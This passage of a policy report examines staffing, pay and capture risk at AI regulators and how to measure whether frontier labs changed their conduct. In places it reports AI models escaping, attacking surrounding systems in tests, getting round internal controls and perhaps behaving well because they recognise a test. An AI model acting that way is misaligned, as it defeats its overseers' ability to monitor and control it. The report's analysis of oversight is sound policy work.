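| Ofcom's online safety group (UK) | About 350 (early 2024) | – | – | Information on demand | Over 100,000 services |
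| The Commission's Digital Services Act team | Target of 200 (2025) | About 30 at its algorithm centre in Seville | About €45 million from fees (2024) | Data and algorithms, on demand | About 25 very large platforms and search engines |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,200 (2023) | About a dozen technologists (2023) | $430 million (2023) | Documents, by subpoena | Most businesses |

Most staff at the Californian and Illinois agencies deal with fires, floods and other emergencies, so total headcounts would be a poor measure of the agencies' expertise in AI. SB 53 doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services to employ anyone who understands AI models. New York's Department of Financial Services has supervised financial firms' cybersecurity under its own regulation since 2017. That experience should help the department's new office understand reports of hacking, but not tests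 of what a model can do.

The US centre and the UK institute have the opposite problem, because they have experts but no power over labs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the US centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government's export order in June, but the results apparently had little effect on it. No lab or federal agency has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

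Testing also takes computing power. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get what it needs. Renting from a cloud company could be risky for tests that involve secret data or an unreleased model, and the company may be one of the firms the office oversees.

### Why staff per firm is misleading

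Dividing technical staff by the number of firms makes the AI Office look generously staffed. If at least 21 of the safety unit's 40 people are technical and ten firms build the most capable models, the unit has at least two specialists per firm. The Seville centre has about 1.2 scientists for each very large platform. Stein and colleagues estimated that 1,207 people at the FDA's device centre worked on auditing. If 80% of them are technical, the centre has one specialist for about every 19 firms.

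By this measure, the EU's safety unit is about 40 times better staffed than the FDA's device centre. But many device companies make simple products such as bandages, and in a given year most submit nothing that needs a long review. A frontier lab may release several models a year, each with thousands of pages of test records, and may change them every few weeks.

A better comparison is between the number of officials and the number of lab employees whose work they follow. If a lab has 200 employees who test models and build safeguards, two officials have to follow the work of 100 people each. It also matters whether the officials' skills match the risks. Virkkunen said that many of the unit's technical staff come from cybersecurity, which helps with hacking tests but much less with judging whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

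### The 2024 estimates

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They divided each regulator's estimated auditing staff by the revenue of the industry it audits, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for US advanced AI revenue in 2024.

| Regulator | Auditing staff | US revenue in the sum | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to $25 billion |
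|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | About 720 |
| FDA device centre | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | About 160 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cybersecurity only | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | About 1,670 |

Stein and colleagues presented these results as ranges, such as 600 to 900 for aviation, and concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US would need hundreds of auditors if the risks stayed serious and uncertain. They called the numbers rough approximations, and that caution is justified, particularly for nuclear power. The nuclear row counts spending on cybersecurity at nuclear plants as revenue, whereas the aviation row uses revenue from commercial aircraft. American reactors generate about 775 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $31 billion at $40 each. Using that figure as the revenue for the 36 staff gives a scaled estimate of 29 people instead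 of 1,670. The row also seems to contain an arithmetic error, because 36 divided by 0.36 is 100, not 66.7.

The staff counts depend on assumptions too. For aviation, Stein and colleagues started with 5,140 people in the FAA's flight standards service and 1,354 in aircraft certification. They assumed that each service divided its staff equally among its tasks, then counted only the staff on tasks that resembled auditing.

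They estimate that technical staff make up 70–90% of the workforce at aviation and medical device regulators, and 40–60% in nuclear cybersecurity. Some of these estimates came from recruitment pages. For example, they inferred that at least half of the nuclear regulator's staff were technical because it said it focused its recruitment on engineers, scientists and security professionals. An agency's recruitment priorities may not reflect its current staff.

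Since 2024, revenue has become a much worse guide to how many auditors are needed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion. At the FAA's ratio, that one company would need nearly 2,000 government auditors, up from about 160 a year earlier. Anthropic's models have become more capable, but the work of auditing them almost certainly hasn't grown twelvefold. A lab that sells the same model to ten times as many customers doesn't need ten times as many tests of whether the model can design a pathogen.

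Stein and colleagues' other method avoids this problem by estimating the work needed to audit each model. They asked 11 specialists from labs, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each part of an audit would take. For the near future, if the risks proved serious, the specialists estimated that each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by experts, attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an agency that audited one model a month would need 40 to 400 people for the tests alone.

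That range is too wide to set a budget from, and 11 people is a small sample. But the range depends on the number of models and the depth of the tests, both of which a legislature can decide.

### Matching staff to duties

A state that only receives incident reports needs few specialists. They have to read a lab's account of an escaped agent and recognise, for example, that stolen passwords could still be in use. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times would take five people, because there are 168 hours in a week and each person works about 33 after leave and training. They need experience of responding to cyberattacks and should know how AI agents use tools and accounts.

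Judging a framework takes different skills. The official has to know what a lab could have promised and which words make a promise empty. Stelling and colleagues did this for 12 companies using public documents, so a handful of experts could probably review every lab's framework each year. They would need some experience building or attacking models, because a bank examiner could spot a missing deadline but might not notice that a lab's biological test uses a model trained to refuse.

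To repeat an evaluation, an agency needs people who can run the model, write new tests and draw out abilities the lab missed. It also needs secure computers, specialists in each threat, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on one threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

Refusing a release demands the most, because the lab will challenge the decision with its own experts. Suppose ten labs each submit four models a year, each review lasts 90 days, and 12 people review each model. On average there are

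40 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 10

reviews in progress at once, which takes about 120 people. If each of three dangers needs its own team of 12, the agency needs about 355 people, plus lawyers. An agency with 40 people would have to skip reviews, miss deadlines or accept the labs' own results.

A legislature can choose a duty first and then hire people who can enforce it, or it can choose duties that the available staff can enforce. New York's Department of Financial Services could enforce filing deadlines in its first month of overseeing AI developers, but it could not responsibly decide whether a new model is safe to release. Licensed verifiers could do some of the testing, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise when it was done badly.

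### The Boeing 737 MAX

When it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had far more engineers than any AI regulator, but too few of them worked closely on the part of the design that failed. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did these checks, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

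Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. The original design limited the movement to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made the 737 MAX's flight-control software more powerful. Key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not know, and Boeing hadn't sent them documents describing the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made the software repeatedly push the nose down on two aircraft, and both crashed.

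A lack of engineers was only part of the cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A bigger office might have been deceived too, though engineers who worked closely with the flight-test team would have had another way to learn the truth. The FAA also made a poor decision with information it did have. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed.

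American aviation became very safe during decades of delegation, so the case doesn't prove that regulators should do every test themselves. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA a say over which employees may act for it and restricted delegation for new safety-critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them.

An AI law could make the same distinction by letting a lab's staff run routine tests while officials examine anything that changes the basis for an earlier approval. If a lab gave its coding agent permission to change security settings after the agency had approved its safeguards, the agency's own engineers should review that change. The lab should have to tell those engineers directly, because telling a different team at the FAA did not work with the 737 MAX.

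### Pay and slow hiring

Most people with the right experience can earn much more elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical jobs, in US dollars.

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical roles | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior technical roles | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, technical roles | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading labs' European offices, senior technical roles | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

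The figures for labs come from salary-reporting websites and leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The EU figures leave out allowances, and EU staff don't pay national income tax on their salaries, so the difference in take-home pay between Brussels and London is smaller than it appears in the table. Both still pay far less than the labs. American agencies face a similar problem, since the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025.

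Besides pay, contract terms and eligibility rules make hiring harder in Brussels. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes British and American researchers. They must also know a second EU language and pass the Commission's standard selection test. The 40 posts include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so the technical teams will grow by fewer than 40 people.

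The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, but no direct background in AI safety. By contrast, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs within three months of its founding, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The AI Office has had some success too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for it in two rounds in 2024.

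Several staffing targets have been proposed for the EU AI Office. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the whole AI Act. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A member of the European Parliament argued in the European Business Review for over 200 people across the safety and regulation units, to match the target for the Digital Services Act team. These targets leave open how the Commission would recruit that many specialists.

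### Ways to get more expertise

The best experimental evidence on public pay comes from a very different setting. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican programme that recruited community-development workers, offering 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The higher wage made candidates more likely to accept and attracted more able applicants, who showed no sign of caring less about public service. A raise from $109,000 to $175,000 probably wouldn't tempt someone who cares mainly about money and could earn $400,000 at a lab, but it could make public service affordable for people who already want to do it.

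Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay more than the ordinary federal scale since 2002, and a 2016 law gave the FDA similar freedom for scientific and technical staff. An AI statute could copy either provision. Without such a provision, a bigger budget might only let a regulator hire more people at salaries that the best candidates refuse.

Secondments are cheaper. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told a House hearing that the US centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short tours bring in current knowledge of how labs work. But if someone needs six months to get security clearance and learn the agency's methods, a two-year tour gives the agency only 18 useful months. An agency that relied entirely on secondments would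 also keep losing the people who remember what labs had previously told it.

Charging fees to regulated companies can make a regulator's funding steadier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews since 1992. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that extra staff sped up drug reviews no matter who paid for the staff. But drug companies got review deadlines in return for their fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed the data. An AI law can charge labs fees without promising them decisions by a deadline.

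The Digital Services Act caps each company's supervisory fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar formula would exempt a lab that spends billions on training and hasn't yet made a profit. A fee based on revenue or training compute would avoid this. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act, so drafters should put the method in the law itself or in properly delegated rules.

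Governments could also share experts. If California, New York and Illinois each hired ten evaluators, all three teams might test the same models for the same dangers. One joint team of 30 could have separate groups for cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The state laws would have to let officials share confidential material with the team. The US centre and the UK institute have already agreed to share research and testing, but a government that relies on a foreign institute may lose access when it most needs it.

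The main proposal in Congress is to give the US centre more money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. A narrower bill provides $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Even if Congress authorised the larger sum, it would have to approve the spending in a separate law.

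If the centre spent half its budget on technical staff, each costing $400,000 a year including benefits, it could employ 125 of them on a budget of $100 million and about 19 on its present $15 million. The larger team could carry out the 40 yearly reviews in the earlier example if each review examined one danger. The centre would still have no right to demand a model, so a lab that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

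### Capture or ignorance

People who understand frontier models have mostly worked at labs, and many will want to work there again. A regulator that hires them risks capture, which means coming to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway also objects that the US centre isn't independent of industry, because it tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government.

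Research on officials who move to industry gives mixed results. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases. Those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases advertised their skill, though some lawyers based in Washington showed signs of leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a clearer problem at the US Patent Office, where examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and this leniency lowered the quality of patents.

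The difference probably depends on what future employers want and what they can see. Law firms that defend companies want lawyers who win, and can see who does because court cases are public. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders check. An AI evaluator who decides in private how hard to test a model is more like the examiner. Publishing evaluators' methods and main results would therefore help, but in June the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments.

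Excluding people with lab experience can also do serious damage. In April the White House removed the US centre's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor resigned after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader. Officials who worry that a former Anthropic employee will favour Anthropic can keep that person away from Anthropic's models and still benefit from his knowledge of other developers' models.

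Politicians can capture an agency too. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. This might bring the centre's evidence closer to decision-makers, but it would also make it easier for them to suppress an inconvenient result. A statute could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to send its findings to Congress as well.

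Most of these regulators currently seem to be at greater risk from a lack of expertise than from capture, in which their experts come to favour the labs they oversee. An agency without experts has to trust whatever the lab tells it, whereas if a captured expert overlooks a fault, a colleague may still find it. The risk of capture will grow as agencies get the power to block releases, because labs will have more to gain from a favourable decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors permanently at power plants, limits each inspector to seven years at one site. Frontier AI changes faster, so a limit of two years with one lab might be better.

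A waiting period before evaluators can join a lab they have tested makes the evaluator's job less attractive, unless the agency pays their salaries during the wait. Six months' salary for someone earning $170,000 a year costs $85,000. If ten people left each year, the annual total would be $850,000, less than 1% of the proposed $100 million budget.

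## Finding out whether labs have changed what they do

Even a regulator with expert staff can mistake a new document for a change in a lab's conduct. A lab changes its conduct when it runs a test it would otherwise have skipped, delays or alters a release, moves staff or computing power to safety work, or discloses an incident it would have kept quiet. If it publishes a new 40-page framework in January but its testers run the same tests in February as they ran in December, its conduct has stayed the same.

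It's hard to know what a lab would have done without the law. Evaluators usually compare many firms that a law covers with many that it doesn't, but only five to eight companies build frontier models. If a law had no effect, and each of five labs was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would improve about 3% of the time. At least four would improve about 19% of the time, so improvement at only four of the five is weak evidence that the law worked. Labs also react to the same news, so all five may improve for a single reason unrelated to the law.

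Changes in labs' practices have several possible causes, which overlap in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). The EU's duties began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. A lab that tightened its security in August 2026 might have been responding to any of these, or to customers who wanted a safer product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect labs' practices. There is more evidence now, but much of it is still about labs' documents rather than their practices.

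### What labs promise

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks before Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, so their scores are a useful baseline. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%.

None of the 12 companies scored above 50% in any of the four areas of risk management, and none published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were. Seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would reach 54% overall, three times the median. If a lab calls a commitment impractical, drafters can use this figure to argue that a competitor may already have made it.

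A high score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model and its tests), although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven companies. Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of what it changed. Those accounts didn't describe 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to tell what had changed and in which direction, and didn't mention 30% at all. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

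Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes, but Zhu found no improvement after that date. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. Those groups contain different companies, so the two labs that appear in both are a better comparison. Anthropic's share of unclearly identified changes rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%, which gives no sign of a common effect.

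xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 that made 44 material changes. If that document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the company seems to have owed the public a justification.

Zhu's exact percentages warrant some caution because Claude models did much of the classification, and no human classified the changes independently of the author. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. The finding that most changes weakened commitments was more consistent when different models repeated the work.

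### What the scorecards show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their practices as well as their documents. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades, which convert to a scale from 0 to 4.3. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June.

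| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The three Chinese companies at the bottom are a rough comparison group, since American state laws probably affect them much less. They lost 0.30 points on average, while the five American companies lost 0.08. The difference could reflect a small benefit of the laws, but it depends heavily on individual companies. Without xAI, the American companies gained 0.03 on average. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new panel member, so the two editions aren't fully comparable.

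The grades for particular areas suggest that documents improved more than practice. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, but its grade for the risk assessments it carried out fell from B to C+. OpenAI's framework grade stayed at C+, and its risk assessment grade also fell from B to C+. Meta improved on both.

Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Such promises had been common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

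There is less evidence on how companies follow the EU Code, partly because they send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. Zhu points out that the office already receives every framework update, so it could measure undisclosed changes for every signatory without a new law.

### Three practices over time

Looking at when a specific practice changed gives a better idea of the cause than an overall grade does.

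| Practice | Earlier conduct | What changed | What probably came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a model before wide internal use | OpenAI finished outside testing only after "some period of broad internal use" | In 2026 OpenAI required Astra, a new model, to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use | Incident |
| Outside testing before release | Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary agreements with the US testing centre | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements after Mythos appeared in April 2026 | Promise, then alarm about a model |
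| Publishing a report at release | In 2025 Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late, and xAI's for Grok 4 six weeks late | xAI published a card for Grok 4 Fast on its launch day, 19 September 2025 | Promise and public criticism, perhaps with help from the coming law |

SB 53 already required frameworks to cover internal use when OpenAI described its testing to the Future of Life Institute in 2026. The law may have encouraged labs to write about internal use, but OpenAI announced its new evaluation requirement only after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing related to internal use, so other companies may have done no better.

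American state law can't explain much of the growth in outside testing, because no state law in force requires it. CSIS notes that California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. The EU Code asks for independent evaluators and may have had some influence. An agreement to test is also weaker evidence of change than a test, and the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

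The dates of release reports show how a law can influence developers before it takes effect. California's legislature passed SB 53 on 13 September 2025, six days before xAI released Grok 4 Fast, and Governor Newsom signed it ten days after the release. xAI may have been preparing for the law, or it may have been trying to avoid the kind of criticism it received over Grok 4. An evaluator who took December 2025 as the baseline would find xAI already publishing on time and miss any earlier effect of the bill.

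### OpenAI in August 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is the clearest recent example of a lab changing its conduct. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed this work piece by piece under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

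OpenAI's unreleased model Astra gave the company another reason to slow down. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed the Critical rating and said that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

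OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. The company also reported a change in the model itself. In a test based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and a model might behave well because it recognises the scenario.

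Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra earlier, after the breach. After the two-week pause, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. None of the three OpenAI posts gives the original planned release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was.

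On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get round a lab's internal controls. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to let federal and international frameworks count towards compliance with state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

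One explanation is that the breach and the Astra results frightened OpenAI. It gave both as reasons for slowing down, and it asked California to require monitoring similar to what it had just found missing in its own tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised parts of the request but thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release.

Legal risk may also have mattered. SB 53 itself probably didn't force the pause, because the promise to halt at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, not the document OpenAI uses to comply with the act. None of the three posts mentions SB 53. But quick repairs could help the company in a later investigation or lawsuit, and California began both within three months. Asking legislators to add a rule about breaking into other organisations' systems also supports the argument that the existing rules didn't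 cover the July breach.

The request could also help OpenAI against its rivals, because once it has paid for monitoring, it benefits if competitors must pay too. In 2025 the company warned Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, partly answered this objection by proposing that frontier rules apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. That would spare start-ups but still raise costs for large competitors. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading labs were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

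These motives are compatible, and the pause and the request should be judged separately. OpenAI gave up time and computing power for the pause, and its timing suggests that the breach and the Astra tests were the main causes. OpenAI gave up much less by making the request, because California's legislative session was almost over and the four state bills that Lehane endorsed in September had already passed the legislature. It would be stronger evidence of sincere concern if OpenAI were still paying for this monitoring in two years, with no law requiring it and after its rivals had stopped.

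### Writing the evaluation into the act

A legislature can make these judgements easier by deciding what to measure before its law takes effect. The following clause is an illustration.

> Before the duties in this act begin, the Agency shall collect the records in Schedule E for every frontier model that a large developer released in the 24 months before this bill's introduction. It shall collect the same records for every later release. Approved independent researchers shall have secure access to all these records. No developer may veto the researchers' findings. Three years after the duties begin, the Agency shall publish an evaluation, and the legislature shall hold a hearing on it within 90 days.

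The baseline period ends when legislators introduce the bill, because labs may start preparing before it passes. It's too late to collect a clean baseline for SB 53, although California could still ask labs for old records. Illinois has a better opportunity because its audit duty starts a year after the rest of its act. Its officials could collect records throughout 2027 and see whether anything changes when audits begin in 2028, though labs already know the audits are coming.

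Schedule E should contain facts about conduct, and the evaluator should expect labs to improve the numbers in unhelpful ways.

| Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Days between the risk assessment and the start of wide internal use | The lab calls early use a trial |
| Share of listed dangers that outsiders tested before release | Outsiders get two days and a weak version of the model |
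| Days between release and the public report | The report is on time but nearly empty |
| Releases that the lab delayed, restricted or changed because of a test, with the planned and actual dates | The lab sets an early date so that it can claim a delay |
| Safety staff and computing power, as shares of the lab's total | The lab gives existing staff new job titles |
| Days between the first sign of an incident and the report to officials | The lab monitors less, so it sees fewer signs |
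| Each change to the framework, and whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment | The lab splits one improvement into ten |

For the last indicator, Zhu proposes that labs list every material change to a commitment and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Officials should interpret incident counts with particular care, because a lab with better monitoring will find more incidents. They should therefore also check a random sample of test logs for incidents that the lab missed or didn't report.

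Researchers need a legal right to the records because voluntary surveys are unreliable. Only five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and xAI, whose score fell by almost half, didn't respond. The agency could remove details that would help an attacker, but it should have to explain each removal. Researchers should also be able to interview staff in confidence and ask what they would have done without the law. Employees may not know or may give a flattering answer, so researchers should compare their answers with the dated records.

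Random inspections would provide stronger evidence about cause. Suppose ten labs each release four models a year. The agency could choose half of the releases at random, tell the labs in advance that it will inspect those closely, and compare them with the rest. After three years there would be 60 releases in each group. If outsiders finish testing before release for 50% of the ordinary releases and 75% of the inspected ones, this comparison would usually detect the difference. It would usually miss a rise from 50% to 60%, which would take about 770 releases in total, or 19 years, to detect reliably.

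Those figures are optimistic because releases from the same lab aren't independent. A lab may also improve its procedure for every model once it expects some inspections. That would be good for safety, but it would make the inspections look less effective than they are. The comparison measures only the effect of inspection, because the law's other duties would apply to both groups.

The review date shouldn't make the duties expire, since labs might then delay expensive changes, hoping the law would lapse. The act could instead set the consequences of the review in advance. For example, if by the third year outsiders have tested fewer than three-quarters of releases before launch, the agency would have to propose, within six months, a binding minimum for outside testing.
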